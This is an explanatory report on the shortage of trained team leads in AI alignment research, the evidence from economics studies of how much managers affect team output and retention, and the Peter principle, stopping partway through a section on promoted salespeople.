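# Management training, coaching and research-manager roles for new alignment team leads

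## What a research team lead does and why alignment teams lack them

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Small teams do much of this work, and each usually has a lead, a researcher responsible for both the team's research direction and its members. New leads tend to come from research roles, often with no preparation for managing people. Three main kinds of help are available. Management training teaches the skills of the job, usually to a group, with practice and feedback. In coaching, a trained person helps a client set and reach the client's own goals through a series of one-to-one conversations. Some fellowships, which are programmes of a few months for people entering the field, employ research managers to help with planning, accountability, people problems and careers.

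Suppose an employer gives a strong individual researcher four people to lead. Until now, she has spent most of her week coding. *What is it like doing AI safety work* describes a day of empirical work for the alignment researcher Alex Turner as about six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation. As a team lead, she meets each of the four every week, reads their plans and comments on their drafts. In *About my Job*, a research manager at MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, allows about 30 minutes per person for meeting and another 60 for follow-up. At that rate, managing four people takes six hours a week, as long as Turner spends coding in a day, and that doesn't include deciding what the team should study.

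The kind of work changes too. One of the four has been stuck for two weeks and hasn't mentioned it. Another wants to know whether he'll have a job after March. She could fix a third person's bug in twenty minutes, but if she does that every time, he will never learn to do it himself. She used to find out within an hour whether her code worked, but now she may not know for months whether she gave someone the right project. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that feedback takes minutes or hours for code, weeks or months for a research direction, and months for a whole project.

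Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but took over his team when its lead stepped down a few months later. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, wrote that he had no management experience at the time. He now leads about eight people. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Andrew Draganov was taking part in LASR Labs, a London research programme, when Arcadia Impact asked him to help with a funding application. His role grew as more work came up. Four months into building the team, he was research lead and stand-in programme manager for a group of eight, and was advertising for someone to take over as programme manager. Both accounts come from people who are fairly happy with how it went, and researchers who led a team badly and went back to their experiments don't often write about it.

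### The skills the job needs

Some employers split the job between two people. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* describes a manager who works alongside a research lead with no management duties. The manager's tasks include planning, execution, careers, performance, hiring and relations with other teams, and the two share responsibility for direction. A team lead without such a partner does both jobs.

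Setting research direction draws on research taste, which is judgement about which questions to pursue, how to scope them and when to stop. Nanda stresses that taste matters at every level, from choosing a problem to designing a single experiment. He advises newcomers to put off worrying about it and to rely on a mentor's taste if they can; on a team, the lead is the person whose taste the others rely on.

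Project management means turning a research direction into tasks, dates and owners, and noticing when work falls behind. This is difficult in research because for much of a project nobody knows what the plan should be. In interpretability, Nanda's field, exploring before there is a hypothesis to test often takes more than half the time. Demanding weekly milestones will push people out of this stage too early, but a lead still needs to check on progress so that nobody is stuck there five months later.

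People management covers goal-setting, feedback, development, wellbeing and hiring, though hiring is different enough in practice to treat separately. Managers can be too controlling or too supportive. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders*, a 2026 post by a practitioner, describes a technical manager who wants a written list of outcomes from each person every morning, a report every evening and a slideshow for the weekly one-to-one, which the team dislikes. The MATS research manager admits to being tempted to be so supportive early on that a fellow spends weeks on uninformative experiments. Nanda calls managing "a very different skill from being a good researcher", and adds that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, partly because they have no time.

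Hiring takes more of a lead's time than newcomers may expect. Draganov paid 50 applicants about $200 each, roughly $10,000 in total, to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and the team graded the proposals anonymously. At fifteen minutes each, reading them would take more than twelve hours. He thinks the work test and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the full process did. He mostly learned from the interviews whether someone would fit in.

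A team lead also has to deal with the rest of the organisation, which controls the budget, computing power and approval of new posts. Nanda credits his manager, Rohin Shah, with moving DeepMind in safer directions, largely by being a technical adviser whom senior people trust. He says building such a reputation takes a lot of time away from research.

### Lead, mentor, research manager, coach

A researcher whose project has stalled might talk to four people with different jobs. A mentor is a senior researcher who supervises the research content of a fellow's project, and will say, for example, that an experiment can't answer the research question. A research manager will ask about the plan for the next two weeks and whether the fellow has told the mentor about the problem. A coach will ask what the researcher wants to happen, and mostly let them work out the answer. The team lead has to do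 some of all three, and then decide whether the project continues and what to write in the performance review.

Fellowships deliberately split supervision between mentors and research managers. In 2023, mentors at ERA, a fellowship on existential risk, provided subject expertise while research managers oversaw projects and professional development. This division lets a mentor supervise more fellows with less time for each. Nanda takes on about eight MATS fellows roughly every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code. A team lead has to be more involved with direct reports.

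The title "research manager" refers to different jobs at different organizations. At Anthropic, a research manager is a line manager with authority over careers and performance, and the company asks for at least two to five years' experience managing technical teams. A research manager at a fellowship usually doesn't have that authority or set the research direction.

### How good is the evidence of a shortage?

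The most direct evidence comes from interviews MATS held in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed and could not find. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people able to supervise juniors. Even where there is money for more posts, each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well. So organisations hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, because they can't risk a bad hire. Some larger organisations did have people free to supervise, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

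That response probably feeds the shortage. A team that hires only people who can work alone gives nobody any practice at supervising.

Teichman acknowledges that his report is a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, that MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and that governance got fewer interviews than technical work. He doesn't say how many interviewees raised the shortage or how many posts are empty. MATS also trains junior researchers and employs research managers, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of supervisors, though hiring managers are still the people best placed to know whether there is one.

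The 2025 interviews update an earlier round. In May 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, reported on 31 anonymous conversations of between 30 minutes and two hours (yams is a forum username). They sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors think up new research agendas and link theory to experiment.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one.
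- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but do their best work as communicators, people managers and project managers.

Organisations with fewer than ten staff rarely wanted Amplifiers, since they were short of money and the founders did that work. The need became strong at around 20 staff. At the MATS research manager's rate of 90 minutes per person each week, managing 20 people would take 30 hours, which helps explain why. Neither outside recruits nor technical staff moving into management were meeting the demand.

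yams and Jones had set out to check a claim often repeated in the field, that research leadership is the main thing holding AI safety back. They found it only partly accurate. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there soft skills often mattered more than high-level research insight. Several interviewees at growing organisations went further and said that vision and taste seem to go with a lack of collaborative skills such as compromise. If so, the lead's job asks for a combination that hardly exists. But an employer could see that pattern even if the two traits were unrelated in the wider population, because someone with neither would never get the job.

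By late 2025, organisations still wanted Iterators, but demand for Amplifiers was growing, and most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over day-to-day experiments. MATS had not formally checked the 2024 findings against later developments when a reader asked about this.

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2026, puts research management first on its list of hard-to-fill work and calls it "a substantial bottleneck". The roles require some knowledge of the research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience together, and most people drawn to AI safety want to do the research themselves. The article grew out of a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, who also guided both rounds of MATS interviews. 80,000 Hours says other leaders have told it the same, but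 the article and the two rounds of interviews largely reflect Kidd's view.

Other surveys give a more mixed picture. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, reports that the hardest people to find are those who can own and lead work independently. BlueDot also drew up composite profiles of the people its contacts wanted. The engineering lead has "led and grown engineering teams", while the research lead's profile lists publications, a network and good questions but doesn't mention managing people. These profiles are only illustrations, but they hint at how a field ends up with leads who have never managed anyone.

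By contrast, Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, does not include research leads among the hardest profiles to find, which are chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2026, draws on one survey by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, including senior people managers.

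A survey of vacancies may be the wrong way to measure the shortage of research leads. Nanda and Draganov didn't answer advertisements for their jobs; they were nearby when the work needed doing. 80,000 Hours notes that many organisations can't find seasoned managers who understand their thinking, so they train and promote early-career staff into senior posts instead. Those posts then count as filled, whether or not the people in them can manage.

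*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of about three years of publications on the subject, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 and finds that senior researchers are scarce. It finds anecdotes but no systematic data about leaders specifically. That seems right, since those doing the hiring widely report a shortage of people who can supervise and manage, but nobody has measured its size.

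### Reading the evidence on what helps

A randomised trial is better evidence that training or coaching works than customer satisfaction, which any provider can point to. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the support or go without it, then compare the two groups. Random assignment matters because leads who sign up for coaching differ from those who don't, and many sign up when things are at their worst and would tend to improve anyway.

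Different trials use different scales, so researchers convert results into a standardised effect size, usually written *d*:

*d* = (average of the supported group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose team members rate their leads out of five, and trained leads average 3.8, untrained leads 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Dividing the difference of 0.3 by 0.6 gives *d* = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained lead scores higher than about 69% of untrained leads. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Its usefulness depends on what the scale measures, so a *d* of 0.5 on a quiz about giving feedback does not guarantee any effect on a team's research.

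Much of the evidence comes from people rating their own improvement or the help they received. These ratings are easy to collect and show whether people found the help worth their time. But a lead who liked her coach is inclined to believe she improved, and her team may disagree.

Fellowships and coaches like to use the net promoter score, a self-reported measure. Participants rate how likely they are to recommend the service from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it ranges from −100 to +100. If six fellows out of ten answer 9 or 10, three answer 7 or 8 and one answers 5, the score is 60 − 10 = +50. The score measures participants' enthusiasm, which can be high even if they learned nothing.

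### What would count as getting there sooner

People do learn to lead by leading, but they learn slowly, and their first team suffers somewhat in the meantime. The question is whether any form of support helps a new lead become effective sooner than working it out alone.

A direct test would need a definition of "effective" set in advance, perhaps combining the quality of the team's research, its members' ratings of the lead and whether good people stay. It would assign support at random, track leads from the day they first have people to manage, and repeat the measurements over a year or more. A single follow-up at month six might show coached leads ahead, but only later measurements could show whether the others catch up by month nine, which would mean coaching saved three months, or never catch up, which would mean coaching produced better leads.

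The other obstacle is the small number of new leads. A trial needs about 64 leads in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (*d*) of 0.5, and that is more than any one alignment organisation is likely to appoint in a year. The controlled evidence therefore has to come mostly from other occupations, and its usefulness depends on how similar managing researchers is to managing other people.

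## How much a manager changes what a team produces

Preparing new leads better is only worth the money if teams do noticeably better under good managers than under bad ones. That difference is hard to measure, because managers who seem good may simply have good workers or good timing. An employer might give its strongest lead the most promising hires, and ambitious people ask to join teams that are already doing well. Someone who takes over a team two months before it finishes a three-year project will look good that year, mostly because of work done before they arrived.

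Economists use "manager effect" to mean the difference in a team's output that comes from who manages it, with the workers and conditions held constant. The cleanest way to measure it is to assign managers at random, as Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) did in a laboratory experiment for *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* Employers rarely allow this, so most researchers track how people's work changes when they change boss.

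### Following workers who change boss

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) uses unusually good data from a large service company. The data are daily records for 23,878 workers under 1,940 bosses from June 2006 to May 2010, about 5.7 million worker-days in all. The company's name and the exact task are confidential, but the job resembles call-centre work or serving at an airline gate. A computer times each transaction, and an average worker completes 10.26 an hour. Teams average nine people with one boss.

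Suppose Ana's team handles 11 transactions an hour per person and Ben's handles 10. The gap could come from the bosses or the workers, and we can't tell which from the averages alone. But if workers who move from Ben to Ana speed up by 0.8 transactions an hour, and workers who move the other way slow down by the same amount, then 0.8 of the gap comes from the bosses and the other 0.2 from the workers. Workers at the company Lazear and colleagues studied changed boss three or four times a year, and the average boss had 49 different workers over the period, so the researchers could make this comparison for nearly every boss.

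They did it with a regression, which in its main form is:

*q*ᵢₜ = α₀ + αᵢ + *X*ᵢₜβ + (*d*₀ + *d*ⱼ) ÷ *N*ᶿ + φᵢⱼ + εᵢₜ

- *q*ᵢₜ is the number of transactions worker *i* handles per hour on day *t*.
- α₀ is the ability of the average worker, and αᵢ is how far worker *i* is above or below it. This worker effect stops a boss from getting credit for having fast people.
- *X*ᵢₜβ adjusts for the worker's time in the job, the day of the week and the month.
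- *d*₀ is what the average boss contributes, and *d*ⱼ is how far boss *j* is above or below that. The spread of *d*ⱼ is what the study is about.
- *N* is the size of the team, and θ (theta) describes how a boss's attention thins out as the team grows. If θ is 0, a boss is like a lecturer, and an extra listener costs the others nothing. If θ is 1, a boss is like a private tutor, and time spent with one worker is lost to everyone else.
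- φᵢⱼ allows for a particular worker and boss who get on unusually well or badly.
- εᵢₜ is whatever is left over, such as a headache or a difficult customer.

The best estimate of θ was 0.3, which means that doubling a team's size cuts the boss's effect on each worker by about a fifth but raises the effect on the whole team by about three-fifths.

Worker effects account for the possibility that better bosses have better workers, but not for the possibility that a company spots people who are about to improve and moves them to its best bosses. Lazear and colleagues checked for this using new hires, who, according to the company, filled whichever places were open. They scored each boss using experienced workers only, then tested whether the scores predicted the output of newcomers. If the scores were perfect, an extra unit of boss quality would go with an extra unit of output. It went with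 0.7 to 0.8 of a unit, which is good for a prediction about different people. They also found that the relationship between a newcomer's unexplained performance under a first boss and the quality of the second boss was statistically detectable but tiny.

### A nine-person team

In the regression, the standard deviation of the boss effect was 4.74 transactions an hour for a whole team of average size. If boss effects follow a bell curve, a boss at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so they add 1.28 × 4.74 = 6.07 transactions an hour compared with the median boss. A boss at the 10th percentile lowers the team's output by the same amount.

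Nine average workers under an average boss handle about 9 × 10.26 = 92 transactions an hour. From there the rest is addition:

| Team | Transactions an hour |
|---|---|
| Nine workers, boss at the 10th percentile | 86 |
| Nine workers, average boss | 92 |
| Nine workers, boss at the 90th percentile | 98 |
| Ten workers, boss at the 10th percentile | 97 |

Replacing the bad boss with the good one adds about 12 transactions an hour, or 14%. Keeping the bad boss and hiring a tenth worker adds slightly less, about 10, even before accounting for the boss having one more person to supervise.

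Lazear and colleagues write that the variation among bosses is far larger than the variation among workers, whose standard deviation is only 1.33 transactions an hour. This is a little misleading, since they compare a boss's effect on nine people with a worker's effect on one. A standard deviation of boss quality changes each worker's output by about half a transaction an hour, well under the standard deviation among workers. A better worker would therefore raise output at a single desk more than a better boss would, but a better boss raises the output of all nine workers.

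The paper's most quoted figure is that the average boss is 1.75 times as productive as the average worker. Comparing workers' output under different bosses shows how much better one boss is than another, but nobody in the data works without a boss, so the regression can't reliably establish what bosses as a whole contribute. The authors therefore assume that a boss at the 10th percentile is as productive as a worker at the 90th, who handles about 12 transactions an hour. They reason that companies promote good workers, and that someone who was more useful as a worker wouldn't stay a boss for long. The average boss adds 6 more transactions an hour than the boss at the 10th percentile, for a total of 18, which is about 1.75 times the average worker's 10.26.

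The estimate of an average boss's worth depends heavily on that assumption. If a boss at the 10th percentile contributed nothing, the average boss would be worth 6 transactions an hour, or about 0.6 of a worker. The company told the authors that bosses earn 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers, which fits their figure, but companies can overpay managers. Critics of promotion for individual performance also dispute the idea that promotion picks out people who will be good bosses. The 14% gap between good and bad bosses doesn't depend on any of this.

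Workers' risk of leaving at any given time also fell by 12% for each standard deviation increase in boss quality. Bosses in the bottom tenth for quality were themselves more than twice as likely to leave the company as other bosses.

Much of a good boss's influence fades once the worker moves on. About 35% of the difference a particular boss made remained after six months, and 26% after a year. These percentages only measure differences between bosses, so they would miss any lasting benefit from useful tricks that every boss taught new workers. Picker (2012), summarising the first draft of Lazear and colleagues' paper, reported that a boss's main job is teaching skills that last, and people still repeat this. Lazear and colleagues dropped the claim in their 2013 revision and wrote that they had no evidence on whether bosses worked by teaching or by motivating.

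### When nobody can count the output

An engineer's output is harder to measure than a count of transactions, since the most useful person on a software team might spend a month deleting code. In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, Hoffman and Tadelis (2018) studied a large technology firm where, they say, productivity in some jobs is hard even to define. They measured the managers instead, using the firm's annual survey, in which employees rate their manager on questions such as whether they are trustworthy and give enough coaching. More than 95% of employees responded. The data cover thousands of managers and tens of thousands of employees over two years and five months. Engineers make up 36% of the sample, which excludes customer service staff.

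One difficulty is that someone who is fed up and about to quit will probably rate the manager badly. Hoffman and Tadelis handled this in several ways. They used a manager's ratings from one year's survey to correct for error in the other year's. For people who joined partway through, they used ratings that colleagues had given the manager before the newcomer arrived. They also looked at employees who switched managers and at managers who moved to another location or function.

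All of these pointed the same way. Turnover was 60% lower under managers at the 90th percentile for people skills than under those at the 10th. If 10 in 100 people leave a 10th-percentile manager in a year, about 4 in 100 leave a 90th-percentile one. The effect was also strong for the people the firm most wanted to keep.

But employees of the better-rated managers did not consistently get better performance scores, faster pay rises or more promotions. Good people management may make employees happier to stay without making them produce more. Or perhaps the measures are too crude, since an employee's own manager helps to set the performance score, and a demanding manager may give lower scores. The results fit either explanation. The study is good evidence that people management affects who stays, but much weaker evidence that it affects what employees produce.

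Google's Project Oxygen, which began in 2009, is better known among technology companies but is weaker evidence. Google's own analysts used performance reviews and employee surveys to compare its highest- and lowest-rated managers, then listed eight things the good ones did. Being a good coach ranked first, and having the technical skills to advise the team ranked last. But people who like their manager will tend to describe that manager as a good coach, and the analysts did not assign managers to teams, so the list only describes managers whom Google's staff and reviewers approved of. Even the less technical managers at Google probably had considerable technical knowledge, so it doesn't follow that technical skill matters least in a research lead.

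### Putting people in the right jobs

Bosses at the service company mostly didn't choose their workers' tasks, because the workers all did the same task. In most office jobs, deciding who does what is a large part of management, and Minni (2025) found in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible* that it may be the most valuable part. She used ten years of records on more than 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer goods multinational operating in about 100 countries.

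Minni identified good managers by their age when the firm first promoted them to manager, a measure that doesn't depend on how their current team is doing. She called the 26% promoted youngest "high-flyers". The firm regularly rotates managers between teams to further the managers' own careers, and the workers have no say in it. This let her compare teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another, which controls for the disruption of getting a new boss.

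Seven years after gaining a high-flyer as their manager, workers had made 40% more sideways moves within the firm, for example from product development to quality control, and were earning 13% more. Pay can reflect favouritism, so Minni also looked at sales staff in 15 countries, whose results are easier to measure. Three years after gaining a high-flyer, their sales were 0.35 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average salesperson to about the 64th percentile. She attributes 64% of the pay gain to the sideways moves. High-flyers spent 19% more time in one-to-one meetings with their staff, which may be how they learned what each person was good at.

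An earlier draft, Minni (2024), put the pay figure at 30% and estimated that doubling the share of good managers would be associated with 61% more output per worker at a site. The pay figure has since more than halved, and the output figure no longer appears in the summary of results. The abstract of Minni (2026) describes the gains as large and persistent but gives no number. The direction of the effect is the same in all three versions, but it would be unwise to base a budget on its size.

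Minni also found that workers who later lost a high-flyer did no worse than workers who kept one. At the service company, by contrast, three-quarters of a boss's effect was gone in a year. The difference is probably due to the jobs. A boss could give someone processing transactions little besides encouragement, which wears off when the boss leaves. A worker who has moved to a job that suits her keeps that benefit after her manager leaves.

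Some managers may also help the people under them advance. Chen, Hensel and Yao (2025), in *From Followers to Leaders*, studied 2,284 employees on 1,392 projects at a Chinese construction firm that forms a new management team for each project. They rated 222 project managers by how their projects turned out, and counted roughly the top 40% as high-quality. People who had worked under one of these managers were 13 percentage points more likely to be promoted on later projects, compared with an average promotion rate of 27%. They were also roughly twice as likely to become project managers themselves.

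Chen and colleagues think the juniors learned to manage by watching someone do it well. The benefit was largest in jobs that need management skills, which supports this. Those who had worked for top managers also earned slightly larger shares of the bonus pool, though the statistical evidence for that is thin. A good reference from a respected boss could account for some of it. If Chen and colleagues are right, the supply of future leads depends partly on the quality of present ones, so a field with few good managers will have trouble developing more.

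Good managers can also raise productivity by getting people to leave. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied 111 main offices and 383 local branches of Italy's social security agency between 2011 and 2017. Managers there can rarely fire anyone, and they couldn't hire freely during the study. The offices process benefit claims, so she measured productivity by weighting each claim by how long it should take, adding up the weighted claims and dividing by the number of staff. Many managers moved between offices, some because an anti-corruption law requires a change every five years. This let her separate the manager's effect from the office's, much as Lazear and colleagues separated the boss's effect from the workers'.

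A manager one standard deviation better raised productivity by 10%, compared with about 5% at the service company. But managers accounted for only 9% of the variation in productivity between offices, about a third as much as lasting features of the offices themselves. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a productive manager took over. Fenizia mentions anecdotes in which the new manager gives the prestigious, better-paid tasks to more productive juniors, and senior staff decide to retire. The remaining staff kept up with the work without more overtime, and quality didn't fall. Such departures help a large office where some people have stopped trying, but a four-person research team that loses someone loses a quarter of its researchers.

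### Is it the management or the science?

A research lead who produces good results may be good at managing, or may just know which experiments are worth running. This distinction matters more than the total size of the manager effect for deciding what kind of help to give new leads, because a course on giving feedback might make them better managers but won't help them choose experiments.

*Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2019) provides the most direct evidence from research and development. It covers 42 public laboratories in India with more than 12,000 scientific and technical staff. In 1994 the new head of the laboratory network, the chemist Raghunath Mashelkar, wanted the labs to patent their inventions and license them to multinational companies, and he arranged for scientists to share in the licensing income. Many of the existing lab directors hated the idea because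 they feared they would end up running labs for rent, and they controlled the money for equipment. Mashelkar couldn't remove them, so he had to wait until each one finished a six-year contract or turned 60.

This frustrated Mashelkar but helped economists, because labs got new directors at times unrelated to how well they were doing. Over the next decade or so, 36 of the 42 labs changed director. Choudhury and colleagues compared each lab before and after its change with labs that had not yet changed director. They report that patents filed abroad rose by 58% and licensing revenue by 75%. Individual scientists published 11% more articles and received 22% more citations, so the labs didn't seem to be getting more patents by doing less science.

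These large estimates come from few labs. The standard error on the patent estimate is half the estimate, so the data are compatible with almost no effect or with one about twice as large. The main estimates also count patents one year after the change of director and licensing revenue two years after. When the authors counted patents at two years and revenue at one, both estimates fell by about half and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The authors describe the results as qualitatively robust, which overstates how well they held up.

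Even if the numbers are right, they don't isolate the effect of management skill. Mashelkar chose directors who agreed with him. The new directors also tended to have more patents from their time as scientists and more experience abroad, though they didn't differ systematically in the other qualifications measured. So a lab that changed director got someone who supported the new policy and may have been better at the kind of science it rewarded. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the gains to the agreement with Mashelkar, and their interviews support this, since the old directors had been refusing to pay for equipment that scientists needed for commercial work. The result is therefore about what happens when a boss stops blocking the strategy, and none of the measured gain can be credited specifically to better management of people. A director in this network was also responsible for about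 300 staff on average, which is a different job from leading four.

In video games, a producer often manages the budget, schedule and team while a designer works out what the game will be. In *People and process, suits and innovators*, Mollick (2012) used a statistical model to separate the contributions of firms, middle managers and innovators. This is possible because the same people work on different games with different colleagues. OToole (2012), in *Who has a greater impact on a game's financial performance*, reports that the sample was commercial PC games from 1994 to 2006 and that producers influenced revenue more than designers did. According to a Gamerboom article about the study, the games brought in $4 billion in total, and differences between producers mattered more than differences between companies.

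This is some evidence that managing creative people is a skill of its own. Games resemble research in that a few hits matter more than many ordinary releases. But studios tend to give their most anticipated sequels to their most trusted producers, and the model can't entirely separate the effect of those assignments from talent. Producers are also partly responsible for revenue in a way that designers aren't. By this measure, a brilliant, peculiar game that sells badly counts against everyone who made it, and research produces plenty of similar work.

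Hospitals offer another comparison between professional and managerial skill. In 2004, 99% of the people running Chile's public hospitals were doctors. The government then began introducing open competition and better pay for these posts, at different times in different hospitals. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) found that the share of patients who died in hospital fell by about 8%, from an average of 2.6%, over the three years after a hospital adopted the new system. The study found no sign that hospitals had started admitting healthier patients.

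The reform mainly displaced doctors with no management training. Improvements came mostly from hospitals whose new heads had management training, and whether those heads were also doctors made no detectable difference. Hospitals whose new heads had no management training showed no detectable improvement. Higher pay doesn't seem to have made people work harder, because hospitals that reappointed the same person under the new system did no better than before.

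This doesn't prove that the training worked because, as Muñoz and Otero point out, people with a gift for management may be more likely to study it. They also cite a less favourable study of English hospitals, in which Janke, Propper and Sadun found little sign that the person in charge affected performance at all. Still, Chile is a fairly good test of the idea that a distinguished professional will pick up management along the way, and the results there weigh against it. However, unlike a hospital head, who can leave surgery to the surgeons, a research lead with four people can't leave the research direction to somebody else unless the organisation divides the job, as Anthropic does in interpretability.

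None of these studies has established what happens to a team when its manager changes and its research lead stays. An organisation with several teams that split the two roles could find out by tracking them through such changes. The sample would be small, but the lead's scientific ability would stay roughly constant. To study ordinary teams, where one person holds both roles, a researcher would need leads who move between teams and a separate measure of each lead's research ability.

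### How much carries over to an alignment team

A service company can work out which of its bosses are good because a nine-person team completes around 90 transactions an hour, whereas an alignment team might publish four papers a year. Suppose that badly led teams publish four on average, well-led teams publish 14% more, and the number otherwise varies by chance. A study would need more than 200 team-years of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole field would struggle to supply that many, and the study would need even more if it accounted for some papers being worth more than others.

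If a team produces four papers, one may change what several labs do and the other three may have no readers outside the team. A lead who raises output by 14% on a worthless project has achieved nothing. Stopping that project in month two would help the team, even though it would reduce the team's output. Studies based on transactions or benefit claims don't capture this kind of decision, because no boss at the service company had to ask whether the transactions were worth doing.

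The service company figures leave out the lead's largest decision, so the total effect of who leads an alignment team is probably larger than 14%. But the effect they leave out is mostly due to research taste. Minni's findings suggest some overlap between research taste and management skill, since a manager who knows people well can see that someone struggling with theory would be very good at building tools. That's valuable on a research team, though a team of four has fewer jobs to move people between than a multinational.

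Good management also achieves less on a small team, because each improvement reaches fewer people. Under the service company's formula, the gap between a boss at the 10th percentile and one at the 90th is worth about two-thirds of a worker on a team of four, instead of slightly more than one. That may be too low for new leads. The companies in these studies had already had time to remove many of their worst managers, which Lazear and colleagues point out makes their estimates of the spread too small. New leads who were chosen because they were nearby haven't been screened in this way.

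Members of a research team also depend on each other more than the service workers did. Those workers dealt with customers one at a time, and the quality of their colleagues made almost no difference to their own output. On an alignment project, one person's late code can hold up three others, so a lead who notices the delay early saves more than one person's time, though nobody has measured how much.

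The result on staff turnover transfers best to alignment teams. Hoffman and Tadelis studied engineers and other skilled staff in teams of about nine, which is close to the alignment setting, and turnover can be measured without judging the value of anyone's research. When an alignment researcher leaves, the team may lose the only person who understands half of its code, and there are few senior people to replace them. Some departures are beyond any lead's control, though, such as when a grant isn't renewed.

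All of these comparisons are between different people, and no course or coach turns a bad manager into one in the top tenth. A more modest aim would be to raise an average lead by half a standard deviation of boss quality. By the service company's figures, that would add about 3% to the output of a team of four, or roughly seven weeks of one person's work each year. That would easily cover the cost of a few days of training or a course of coaching, if either could improve a lead that much.

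## Promoting the best researcher: the Peter principle and its tests

When a team loses its lead, the obvious replacement is its best researcher. The others respect that person, anyone can check the record, and an employer who picked somebody else would have to explain why. *The Peter Principle*, a 1969 satire of this habit by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, claims that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Employers keep promoting people who do their present job well and stop when they reach a job they do badly, so in time the senior posts fill up with people who can't do them.

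*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) points out that most of the book is about a narrower problem, which is that employers reward performance in the current job and pay little attention to aptitude for management. Economists usually mean this by "the Peter principle". New managers can disappoint because part of the record that earned the promotion may have been luck, or because the new job may need skills that the old one didn't. The two problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

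### Luck wears off

In *The Peter Principle*, Lazear (2004) argues that luck alone would produce disappointing managers, even if employers chose as well as possible. He splits performance into lasting ability and a temporary part, such as luck or measurement error. The employer sees only the total. People who perform well enough to be promoted tend to have had luck as well as ability, and on average the luck doesn't repeat, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

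Lazear gives the example of a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One person in eight succeeds. When the firm asks its new managers to do it again, seven out of eight fail, though nothing about them has changed.

Research is partly luck and partly ability. Suppose researchers at some organisation average 100 points a year, that lasting ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, that luck also has a standard deviation of 10, and that both follow a bell curve. The best guess at someone's lasting ability is then:

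average + (score − average) × (variance of ability ÷ total variance)

The variance is the standard deviation squared, so ability accounts for 100 of the total variance of 200, or half. A researcher who scores 130 is 30 points above average, and the best guess is that 15 of those points will last. The organisation promotes her, and next year she performs at 115. Her ability was probably about 115 all along, although her colleagues conclude that management made her worse. She may still have been the best choice for the promotion.

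An employer can allow for this by setting a higher threshold for promotion. If the lead's job requires a lasting ability of at least 115, the organisation should wait for a score of 130. If luck had a standard deviation of only 3 points, a score of about 116 would be enough. One famous paper is therefore weak grounds for promotion, since its success may depend on whether the idea happened to work and whether another lab reached the result first. Three good projects in a row are much better evidence.

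Lazear concludes that a drop in performance after promotion doesn't show that the employer made a mistake. He adds that demotions are rare, and that employers would reverse more promotions if most were mistakes. This second argument is weaker, because demotion is humiliating and many employers will put up with a poor manager for years to avoid it. Lazear and his co-authors also later found in *The Value of Bosses* that bad bosses often leave, so some mistaken promotions end without a demotion.

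### The new job needs different skills

Lazear's model can also cover skills that don't carry over to the new job. Each person has some general ability, plus an aptitude for the old job that is unrelated to their aptitude for the new one. The best performer in the old job still disappoints after promotion, but general ability carries over, so that person remains the best choice unless the employer knows something else about the candidates.

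Usually the employer does know something else. Suppose Ruth and Omar are both candidates to lead a team, and that 100 is average for each skill:

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | 130 | 110 |
| People management | 90 | 120 |
| Score as lead if research judgement is 40% of the job | 106 | 116 |
| Score as lead if research judgement is 80% of the job | 122 | 112 |

An employer who looks only at research will promote Ruth every time. The two candidates tie when research judgement makes up 60% of the job, so promoting her is a mistake below that share and correct above it. Watching Ruth do research for another year would help to show whether she is really a 130 at research, but it wouldn't reveal her 90 at management.

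The useful comparison for telling the two explanations apart is between new managers and the people the employer could have promoted instead. Comparing new managers with their own past performance isn't enough, because both explanations predict a decline.

### What happened to the top salespeople

Benson and colleagues made that comparison using records from a company that sells software for calculating sales commissions. The records cover 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011 and include 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers. (The 2018 working paper used 214 firms, so older summaries give that number.) Most of the workers sold expensive products to other businesses.

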